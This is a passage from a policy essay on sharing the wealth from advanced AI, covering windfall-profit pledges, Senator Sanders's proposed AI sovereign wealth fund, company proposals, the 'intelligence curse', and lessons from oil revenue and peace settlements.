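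Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has personally pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, whether or not there is a windfall. According to Fortune's October 2026 report on Anthropic's share structure, they can do this without losing their joint control of most shareholder votes.

### Could a pledge make the race safer?

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked whether a pledge to share profits could change how developers behave before any of them gets rich. They adapted an earlier model of a race to build AI powerful enough to change society irreversibly. Each firm has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing.

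Suppose each firm values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 0.5, and the second firm is 0.2 behind the leader in capability. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the second firm can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. Winning that way would be worth slightly less than 0.2, while losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the second firm has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second firm would gain by overtaking it. The leader therefore settles on 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

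Now suppose both firms have pledged half of the prize to good causes, and they value a donated dollar at 80 percent of a dollar kept. Winning safely is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 to a firm, and a safe win by its rival is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. The gap between winning and losing has halved, so the second firm has less reason to skimp on safety. The leader can then raise its safety to 0.72 without being overtaken, which lowers the chance of disaster to 28 percent. Both firms gain, since the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65 and the other firm's from 0.2 to about 0.47. In this example, a pledge of about 65 percent would eliminate the risk.

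Pledges become more attractive as the race gets more dangerous. In Bova and colleagues' main case, two firms face an average disaster risk of 23 percent. They would gain from pledging the whole prize if they valued donated money at least 58 percent as much as money they kept. With five firms, the same formulas give a risk of 45 percent, and the firms would need to value donated money only a third as much.

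This assumes that the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one holdout can block it. A leader already far enough ahead to be completely safe would only lose by signing. The firms must also care quite a lot about where the donations go, which may be true of some founders but is harder to believe of their shareholders.

The model explains why firms would want a binding pledge, but its biggest assumption is that they can make one and that the winner will pay. Bova and colleagues find that firms usually have no reason to abandon the pledge when they learn who is ahead, and they take this as evidence that the pledge is credible. But this finding covers only the period before someone wins. Once a firm has won and avoided disaster, it would be better off keeping everything, and the researchers acknowledge that it might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

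### Plans from OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies' 2026 plans leave most of the sharing to governments. In April, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed ideas the company called "intentionally early and exploratory". They include a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI and, as The Decoder reports, higher capital gains taxes for top earners. The plan does not commit OpenAI to pay anything. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, treats it largely as marketing by a company preparing to go public.

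In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that if AI permanently and greatly reduces the demand for labour, many workers will probably need long-term income support. He suggests funding a universal basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax (quoted in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give people investments instead of an income.

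Anthropic published a separate framework on job losses at the same time and said it was prepared to back the framework with significant funding, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But Congress would have to pass the taxes, and somebody would have to decide when a fall in the demand for labour had become permanent. That could take years, and people who had lost their jobs would need money in the meantime.

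### A public stake in the companies

On 18 June 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The bill would give the public half of every large AI company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a much smaller stake, and President Trump has said he likes the general idea.

| | Sanders's bill | Altman's idea | Trump's idea |
|---|---|---|---|
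| Who gives up shares | Companies with over $200 million a year in AI revenue | Leading American developers | Companies that agree to |
| How much | 50 percent | 5 percent each | Not settled |
| Who benefits | Everyone in the United States | American households | "The American public" |
| Who votes the shares | A public commission | Not settled | Not settled |
| What would bind it | Tax law | An agreement, probably with an act of Congress | An agreement, probably with an act of Congress |
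| Latest known status | Sent to the Senate Finance Committee in June | Early talks in July | No published details by July |

Under the bill, a company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones and give them to a national fund. The definition of an AI company is broad and covers data centres, robotics and the chips used to train or run large models. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

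A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. The president would appoint the members from lists provided by the leaders of the Senate majority and the House of Representatives. No more than four members could belong to one party. The directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit. In the terms used for resource deals, the public would get both a revenue right and a control right.

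*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the senator's office, estimates that the fund could begin by paying everyone in America more than 1,000 dollars a year. An annual payout of 5 percent of 7 trillion dollars would be 350 billion dollars, shared among about 340 million Americans. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values 5 percent of OpenAI at about 42.6 billion dollars. The same payout rate on that stake would give each American about 6 dollars a year, though the total would be larger if other companies also contributed stakes.

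The first payment under the bill could be much smaller than 1,000 dollars. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, because the fund would keep its shares. He conceded that many AI firms are not yet profitable. The companies would have to pay equal dividends on the privately held half, so the fund could collect 350 billion dollars only if they paid out 700 billion in total. If dividends came to 1 percent of the shares' value, which is closer to what large American companies usually pay, the fund would receive 70 billion, or about 200 dollars a person. The bill only authorises the spending, so Congress would also have to approve it each year.

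### Objections to public ownership

A government that owns AI companies may regulate them less strictly. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that even small stakes would give the government a financial reason to help them grow. Sanders answers that the commission could use its votes to block harmful projects, and the bill directs it to promote public safety. But voters would receive payments that depended on the companies' success. If the fund paid $1,000 a person, a safety rule that cut the companies' value by a fifth would eventually cost a family of four about $800 a year. That could make a strict rule unpopular even if the commission wanted it.

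The bill could also discourage investment. Whenever a company issued new shares to investors, it would have to give the fund an equal number, so private investors would supply all the new money and the fund would still own half of the company. Companies that need vast sums for data centres would probably build fewer of them. Sanders might accept this, since he says the public must be able to slow AI down.

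The American Action Forum, a policy institute, objects that government directors on the boards of rival companies could coordinate a whole industry. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes that way, but the institute doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all the directors have the same official goals. This seems a fair criticism. A public fund without board seats would avoid the problem but give up the control that Sanders wants.

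Companies or their shareholders might challenge the forced transfer in court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The bill calls the transfer an excise tax, presumably to rely on Congress's power to tax. The press release also says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses if share prices fell. That is true in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares, but people who relied on the payments would still lose income.

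Some observers suspect that the voluntary plans serve the companies' own interests. Investors told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favour with the administration, which was then deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. The offer could still benefit the public if the shares became valuable. The government's 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, taken in August 2025, had risen nearly 400 percent in value by July 2026, though chip stocks in general had also risen.

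Getting every developer to take part may be difficult. Quartz (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would accept Altman's terms, and Fortune (2026) cited a person close to Anthropic who said the company was not discussing equity with the administration. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, but Columbia Gorge News reported in June 2026 that none existed.

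Roll Call called Sanders's bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and he would then have to reintroduce it.

In 2026, Britain launched a smaller public fund with a different purpose. The 500-million-pound AI venture fund supports domestic start-ups and aims to make the country less dependent on foreign AI. Liam Byrne, a Labour member of parliament, has argued for a British sovereign wealth fund that would give citizens capital of their own.

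### Sharing between countries

Sanders's bill declares that AI is built on the knowledge of humanity and must benefit humanity, but its payments would go only to people in the United States, so a Kenyan writer whose books helped train a model would get nothing. Proposals for international benefit sharing try to address this by passing gains from AI to people or states that would not receive them through the market.

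In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Claire Dennis and colleagues set out three ways to share the benefits of AI between countries. Rich countries or companies could share the inputs for building AI, such as computing power and data, widen access to finished AI systems, or hand over part of the money they make from AI. Their motives could include supporting economic development, giving poorer countries more technological independence, and strengthening international partnerships on AI governance.

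That last motive could make benefit sharing part of a safety agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contains a similar bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology. For AI, a country might accept inspections and limits on dangerous training in return for cheap access to the best models. If the limits cost it 10 billion dollars a year, the access would have to be worth more than that. The country would also have to lose access if it cheated, because otherwise it could take the benefits and continue the dangerous training in secret.

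Sharing benefits is different from sharing power. A country that rents a foreign model at a discount may get better medicine and higher productivity, but the supplier can raise the price, cut off access or build something more dangerous without the country's consent. If the country had its own data centre and a copy of the model, the supplier would find it much harder to abandon the country. But the country could then also remove the model's safeguards or train a more capable successor, which a safety agreement would be meant to prevent.

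Cash carries less of this risk, but it leaves the recipient dependent on the next transfer. Countries could also be given a vote in a joint body that approves the largest training projects. This would give them some power without giving each of them the technology, but the leading states would have to accept that others could outvote them. No treaty yet requires any country to share its AI profits or its decisions about training projects.

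## Which lessons carry over to AI and which do not

Senator Bernie Sanders defends his plan for a public stake in AI companies by pointing to oil-funded sovereign wealth funds such as those of Norway and Alaska. AI income differs from oil revenue in several ways, some of which make a promise to share it easier to keep than a peace deal, and others harder.

### The "intelligence curse" and its critics

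The best-known comparison between AI and resource wealth is the "intelligence curse", an argument by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. It builds on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by taxes gains much more from an educated and productive population than one funded by oil does. Drago and Laine expect that if AI can replace most workers, governments and companies will earn their money from AI and similarly lose their economic reason to invest in people. The effect could be stronger than with oil, because AI keeps improving, does not run out, and might also replace the soldiers and officials that an oil state still needs.

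Lessons from the resource curse suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of it in the average OECD country (mostly rich democracies) in 2022, while oil supplies about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If rich countries came to depend on taxes from a few AI companies about as heavily as Saudi Arabia depends on oil, the curse would be taking hold.

Some oil states have provided for their people much better than others. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had long-serving autocrats and resource income of slightly more than 8,000 dollars a person between 1995 and 2014. By 2010, 9 of every 1,000 young children died in Oman, compared with 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine cite research that credits the threat of revolt with pushing rulers like Oman's to build welfare states. This fits the bargaining model, in which a ruler shares with people who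 can hurt him. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat would remain effective, since a government with advanced AI could probably detect and suppress a revolt.

The argument seems weaker for established democracies, where people keep their votes even if nobody needs their work. Norway already had a stable democracy and a competent civil service when it found oil. Humphreys and Sandbu note that the legal limits on Norway's oil fund are extremely weak and credit its success to the country's wider institutions. Wages could also keep rising while making up a shrinking share of total income. People would then be comfortable but have little leverage.

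*Compute Curse*, a self-described speculative essay, compares the growth of computing power to a resource boom, which can draw money and workers away from other industries. It also raises the objection that people build computing power through deliberate investment rather than discovering it like oil.

That objection matters for sharing, because a government can take most of the rent from an oil well without stopping production. Investors may have paid for an AI developer's data centres because they expected profits, so a government that took most of those profits could end up with fewer data centres and less to share. The contrast is not absolute, because oil companies also risk money on exploration, and AI profits could include a lot of rent if one firm had a lead that its rivals could not copy.

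Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that technology companies do not resemble the oil industries that finance the Norwegian and Alaskan funds. An oil state collects cash as companies pump the oil, but technology companies pay small dividends and reinvest most of their profits. A public shareholder may therefore own a very valuable stake for years and have almost no cash to distribute.

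None of these writers uses the record of peace settlements, and no published work seems to have applied it to AI wealth. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) comes closest. It uses the theory of commitment problems to examine how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It deals with security between states and does not discuss how to divide income. The comparisons below are therefore inferences from the resource cases, and nobody has tested them on AI.

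### How AI income differs from oil revenue

AI profits are harder to collect than oil revenue because companies can move them to other countries. Exxon and its partners could not take their wells out of Chad, which gave the government strong leverage over them. An AI developer could record its profits in a foreign subsidiary or train its next model abroad. Data centres are less mobile than profits because they need land, electricity and chips, so a host government keeps some leverage. Because AI profits are not tied to any group's homeland, they also avoid Morelli and Rohner's worst case, in which most of a country's oil lies under a region that could secede.

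Profit is harder to measure than oil. One meter's reading of the oil in a pipe can be checked against another's, but a company's profit depends on what it counts as a cost. Suppose an AI firm has $3 trillion left after its ordinary costs in a year when world output is $120 trillion. Under the Windfall Clause's illustrative scale, it would owe about $371 billion. If it spent $1.8 trillion of the $3 trillion on research and training runs that count as costs in the same year, its profit would fall to $1.2 trillion and it would owe about $11 billion. This would break no rule, and the firm would probably be more powerful the following year.

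In their full report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that a firm might spend money unnecessarily to keep its profits low. They suggest basing payments on the firm's stock market value instead, since managers cannot easily push that down without angering shareholders. But the firm could then owe money in a year when it made no profit. Still, a listed company has to publish audited accounts, which southern Sudan's leaders never got from Khartoum.

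Aceh's gas was running out when the parties made peace, so Jakarta had less to gain each year by keeping the revenue. AI income may grow instead, so a promise to share it that is cheap to keep at first could become very expensive. A firm that owes $1 billion will pay if refusing would cost it $20 billion in fines and lost business. If it owes $488 billion and the penalty is still $20 billion, it may not. The World Bank lost leverage over Chad in this way when oil prices rose. On the other hand, a growing firm can pay everything it owes and still get richer. But if competitors offer equally good models, most of the gains may go to customers as lower prices, leaving little profit to share.

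Uncertainty about future strength could threaten peace even before anyone's power shifts. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) models a government that transfers resources to a potential rebel group without knowing how well each side will be able to fight. When the uncertainty is small, the government chooses a transfer that secures peace. At intermediate levels, such a transfer exists, but the government prefers to keep more for itself and risk a war. When the uncertainty is too large, no split can guarantee peace. Fast progress in AI could increase this kind of uncertainty between rival states, which would make a deal harder to reach even if the total gains were enormous.

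AI capability may also be a direct source of power. A government has to spend oil money on soldiers or supporters before it can overpower anyone, but a sufficiently capable AI system might carry out cyberattacks or design weapons itself. Patell and Guest warn that penalties which look large today could seem trivial to a state with such a system. They also stress that a decisive advantage may be impossible, because it would require the leading state to be safe from retaliation.

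If capability is power, a deal that shares only money does not share the power. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They keep this claim separate from any right to a say in how the technology is governed, so in the terms of peace deals, they argue for a revenue right and leave the control right open. People who have only a claim to the money are exposed, like Kurdish teachers and police officers, whose pay Baghdad could stop.

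The intended recipients of AI money often have no way to retaliate, unlike South Sudan or the Niger Delta's militants. Workers can strike while companies need them, but that threat weakens as AI takes over their jobs.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a bargain between people and AI systems, but its arithmetic also fits a company and its workers. If the stronger side can secure 80 percent of the value without the weaker side's cooperation, it gains from a deal only when the weaker side's share is below 20 percent. If it can secure 95 percent alone, that limit falls to 5 percent. A penalty on the stronger side for failing to agree raises the limit. In the first case, a penalty worth 30 percent of the value would raise it from 20 to 50 percent.

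Laws and elections are the obvious sources of such a penalty, and citizens can use both. People abroad have no vote in the country where the company is based, so a promise to them is much weaker. But breaking a promise to people without weapons will not restart a war, and paying them does not encourage anyone to use violence to get a share.

### Citizens, rival states and rival developers

Civil war is a poor model for most disputes over AI income. A dispute between an AI company and the public would normally go to a court, a parliament or an election, and neither side would have an army. Civil wars happen where such institutions have failed, so the record of promises made to end them probably understates how reliable promises are in a stable democracy.

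For a company or government that promises citizens a share of AI wealth, the closest resource case is Chad's oil law, because no rebels signed it and the money came from a few foreign companies. Even without a rebellion, the World Bank would have lost influence as Chad's oil income grew. Alaska is a more encouraging comparison because its voters still receive a dividend, despite the cut in 2016.

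The people who run a public fund can also use it to benefit themselves. Humphreys and Sandbu cite the marketing boards that African governments used in the 1970s and 1980s to handle export crops. The boards were supposed to steady incomes, build up savings and support local investment, but governments used them for private gain at the producers' expense. An AI fund in a country with few checks on its rulers could be misused in the same way.

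Organised violence between rival states is a real possibility. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. It also gives reasons to doubt that they would do so over superintelligence. Leaders may dismiss it as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But leaders might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

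Sudan and South Sudan after 2012 are the closest resource case to AI, because each had an army and could cut off the other's oil income. Some states have comparable leverage over AI. Taiwan, for example, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, while a country that only rents foreign models has nothing to withhold. This leverage would last only until the other side found another supplier.

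Money alone may not persuade a strong rival to accept a deal. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that China might refuse to stop developing the most advanced AI in return for a share of the benefits, because the United States could later break the deal and keep the technology. The essay suggests small, reversible steps, such as halting a programme without dismantling it. Southern Sudan kept its army out of a similar fear that the other side would break the deal. But a halted AI programme could lose its value faster than stored weapons, because the other side's models would keep improving.

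*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that no realistic commitment between states can change their incentives when survival is at stake. Patell and Guest are slightly more hopeful. Rivals will not be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it against them. A commitment therefore only has to reduce rivals' fear enough to make war unattractive, and it may only have to do so until they catch up.

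Patell and Guest consider escrow one of the more promising tools. The United States would deposit assets and get them back only if it showed restraint. Chad's escrow account failed because the companies could send new payments elsewhere, but assets already on deposit would avoid that problem. The deposit might still be tiny compared with what a dominant state could gain. Any commitment would also have to survive a change of leaders. In Iraq, the goodwill behind the 2019 salary payments did not outlast the government that showed it.

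The nearest counterparts to rival AI developers among the resource cases, though not close ones, are the RUF in Sierra Leone and UNITA in Angola. Both sold diamonds from their own mines and would have had to give up income they already had, as the winner of an AI race would. Unlike those rebels, developers are subject to courts. Bova and colleagues also argue that the benefits of a pledge to share give developers a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit.

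In their model, a pledge to share the prize reduces risk less when firms doubt that the winner will pay. In the earlier example, a pledge of half the prize lowered the chance of disaster from 60 to 28 percent. If both firms instead see only an even chance that the winner will pay, a safe win is worth 0.95 to a firm on average, and a safe win by its rival is worth 0.575. The leader can then raise its safety level only to about 0.51 before the second firm gains by overtaking it, which leaves a 49 percent chance of disaster. That is about a third of the reduction in risk from a pledge that both firms trust.

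### A pledge of profits and a stake with votes

The resource cases suggested five possible reasons why deals hold, and the first five rows of this table apply them to two designs for sharing AI wealth. One is a contract to donate future profits, like the Windfall Clause. The other is a public stake with voting rights from the start, like the one in Sanders's bill.

| | Pledge of future profits | Voting shares from the start |
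|---|---|---|
| What recipients can do if the other side cheats | Sue | Vote against management, block decisions, sue |
| Who can check the sums | Auditors, and recipients if the contract gives them access | Auditors, private investors, public directors |
| Who could take the right away | The firm, by refusing to pay | Lawmakers, by changing the law |
| Who gets the money | Possibly people worldwide, most with no leverage | Citizens who can vote |
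| What happens if profits soar | The firm gains more by not paying | The stake gains value along with private shares |
| Who could break the promise | The firm | The government or company insiders |
| When | Mostly once a windfall is near | At any time, especially after an election |
| At what cost | Damages, legal fees, lost goodwill | Angry voters, lawsuits from other shareholders |
| Who would notice | Perhaps only the firm at first | Voters, if a regular payment stopped |

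Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argue in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* that a firm rich enough to owe a windfall payment may be powerful enough to avoid paying it. A pledge to share a windfall takes effect only after wealth and power have become concentrated, so the firm could have it "overturned, circumvented, or simply ignored".

Huang and Manning understate how much a firm would owe under the pledge. They write that a firm with profits of 10 percent of world output would donate about 1.8 percent of those profits, but the illustrative scale gives 1.8 percent of world output, or 18 percent of the profits. The donation would be ten times as large as they suggest, which gives the firm a much stronger reason to avoid it.

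The Windfall Clause report offers answers to the simpler ways a firm might avoid its pledge. If the firm moved profits to a subsidiary, the contract could count the subsidiary's profits too. If it tried to pay everything out in dividends first, the law would normally stop it, because a binding pledge is a debt. If it sold its AI to a company that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit. For example, if the technology is worth 3 trillion dollars and the pledge takes two-thirds, the owners keep 1 trillion by holding on to it, but only about 670 billion by selling it for 2 trillion.

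The last answer has a gap, according to *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law. A firm could sell the technology early, before anyone can prove that it will produce a windfall. A court would not take the technology back from a buyer who acted in good faith, and a judge might refuse to award compensation for the lost billions because the loss is too speculative. The recipients would also need the firm's own records to prove their case.

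Breaking the contract could then be cheaper than honoring it. If a firm owes 400 billion dollars and sees a 40 percent chance that a court will make it pay in full, refusing costs it 160 billion on average, plus legal fees. This problem seems most serious before the windfall arrives, when a judge has to guess about the future of AI. Once audited accounts show the profit, the judge can mostly calculate the sum owed.

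A firm might also bribe or threaten officials, or use its own AI to win in court. The Windfall Clause report suggests choosing courts with a strong record of enforcement and making the firm pay the recipients' legal fees. It also proposes giving the recipients any AI that could help the firm in a lawsuit, and perhaps a stake in the company. The report concedes that these measures cannot guarantee the rule of law.

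Governments may be a better safeguard against a firm that grows too powerful. Huang and Manning point out that US authorities broke up the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, even though its revenue at its peak in the 1970s was less than 2 percent of US output. The British Crown eventually took over the East India Company, which had its own armies. States would probably act against an AI giant too, unless its technology had already made it stronger than they are. But a state that seized the windfall might keep it, so this safeguard does little for people in other countries.

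If the public fund holds shares from the start, a firm never has to hand over a fortune it already controls. According to the analysis of English law, a pledge of shares is also better than a pledge of cash, because courts are more willing to order a company to deliver something unique. Private investors would help to protect the public's dividends, since a company could not normally withhold dividends from the fund without withholding them from everyone who held the same kind of share.

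Insiders could still move profits out of the company before anyone divided them, for instance by paying high fees to another firm they owned. Southern Sudanese had similar suspicions about northern service companies. Public directors might catch this if they had good information, which Chad's oversight board lacked.

Votes may also give the public less control than they appear to. On paper, Sankoh's commission could stop any diamond export from Sierra Leone, but his fighters still held the mines. Public directors at an AI company would depend on its engineers to tell them what its models can do and whether staff have followed the board's instructions. Unlike Sankoh's fellow commissioners, they could have a court enforce their decisions, but only if they knew that someone had ignored those decisions.

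Cameron sees a contradiction in using the same shares for control and for income. The government cannot keep its votes for long if it sells shares to raise cash. If the fund sold 5 percent of its holding each year to finance the payments Sanders describes, a 50 percent stake would shrink to about 30 percent after ten years. A fund with half the votes could instead press for higher dividends, though that would slow growth. The conflict is real if the fund is meant to pay people soon, but less serious if the payments can wait.

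Voting shares protect the public mainly against the company. They protect citizens less against their own government, which could spend the dividends on something else or sell the stake, much as Chad abolished its savings fund. Regular payments to households would make either move harder to hide. The choice of commissioners also matters. Sanders's bill gives the president less freedom over them than Kiir had over Machar's ministers, but the commissioners would still be less secure than Aceh's governor, who answers to voters.

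The two designs could also be combined. A company could give shares to an international trust now, so that people abroad would own part of the company and it would have no windfall to hand over later. The Windfall Clause report considers a version with nonvoting shares, which would leave control of the AI in private hands. The trust would also depend on courts in the company's home country, whose government might prefer to keep the money for its own citizens.
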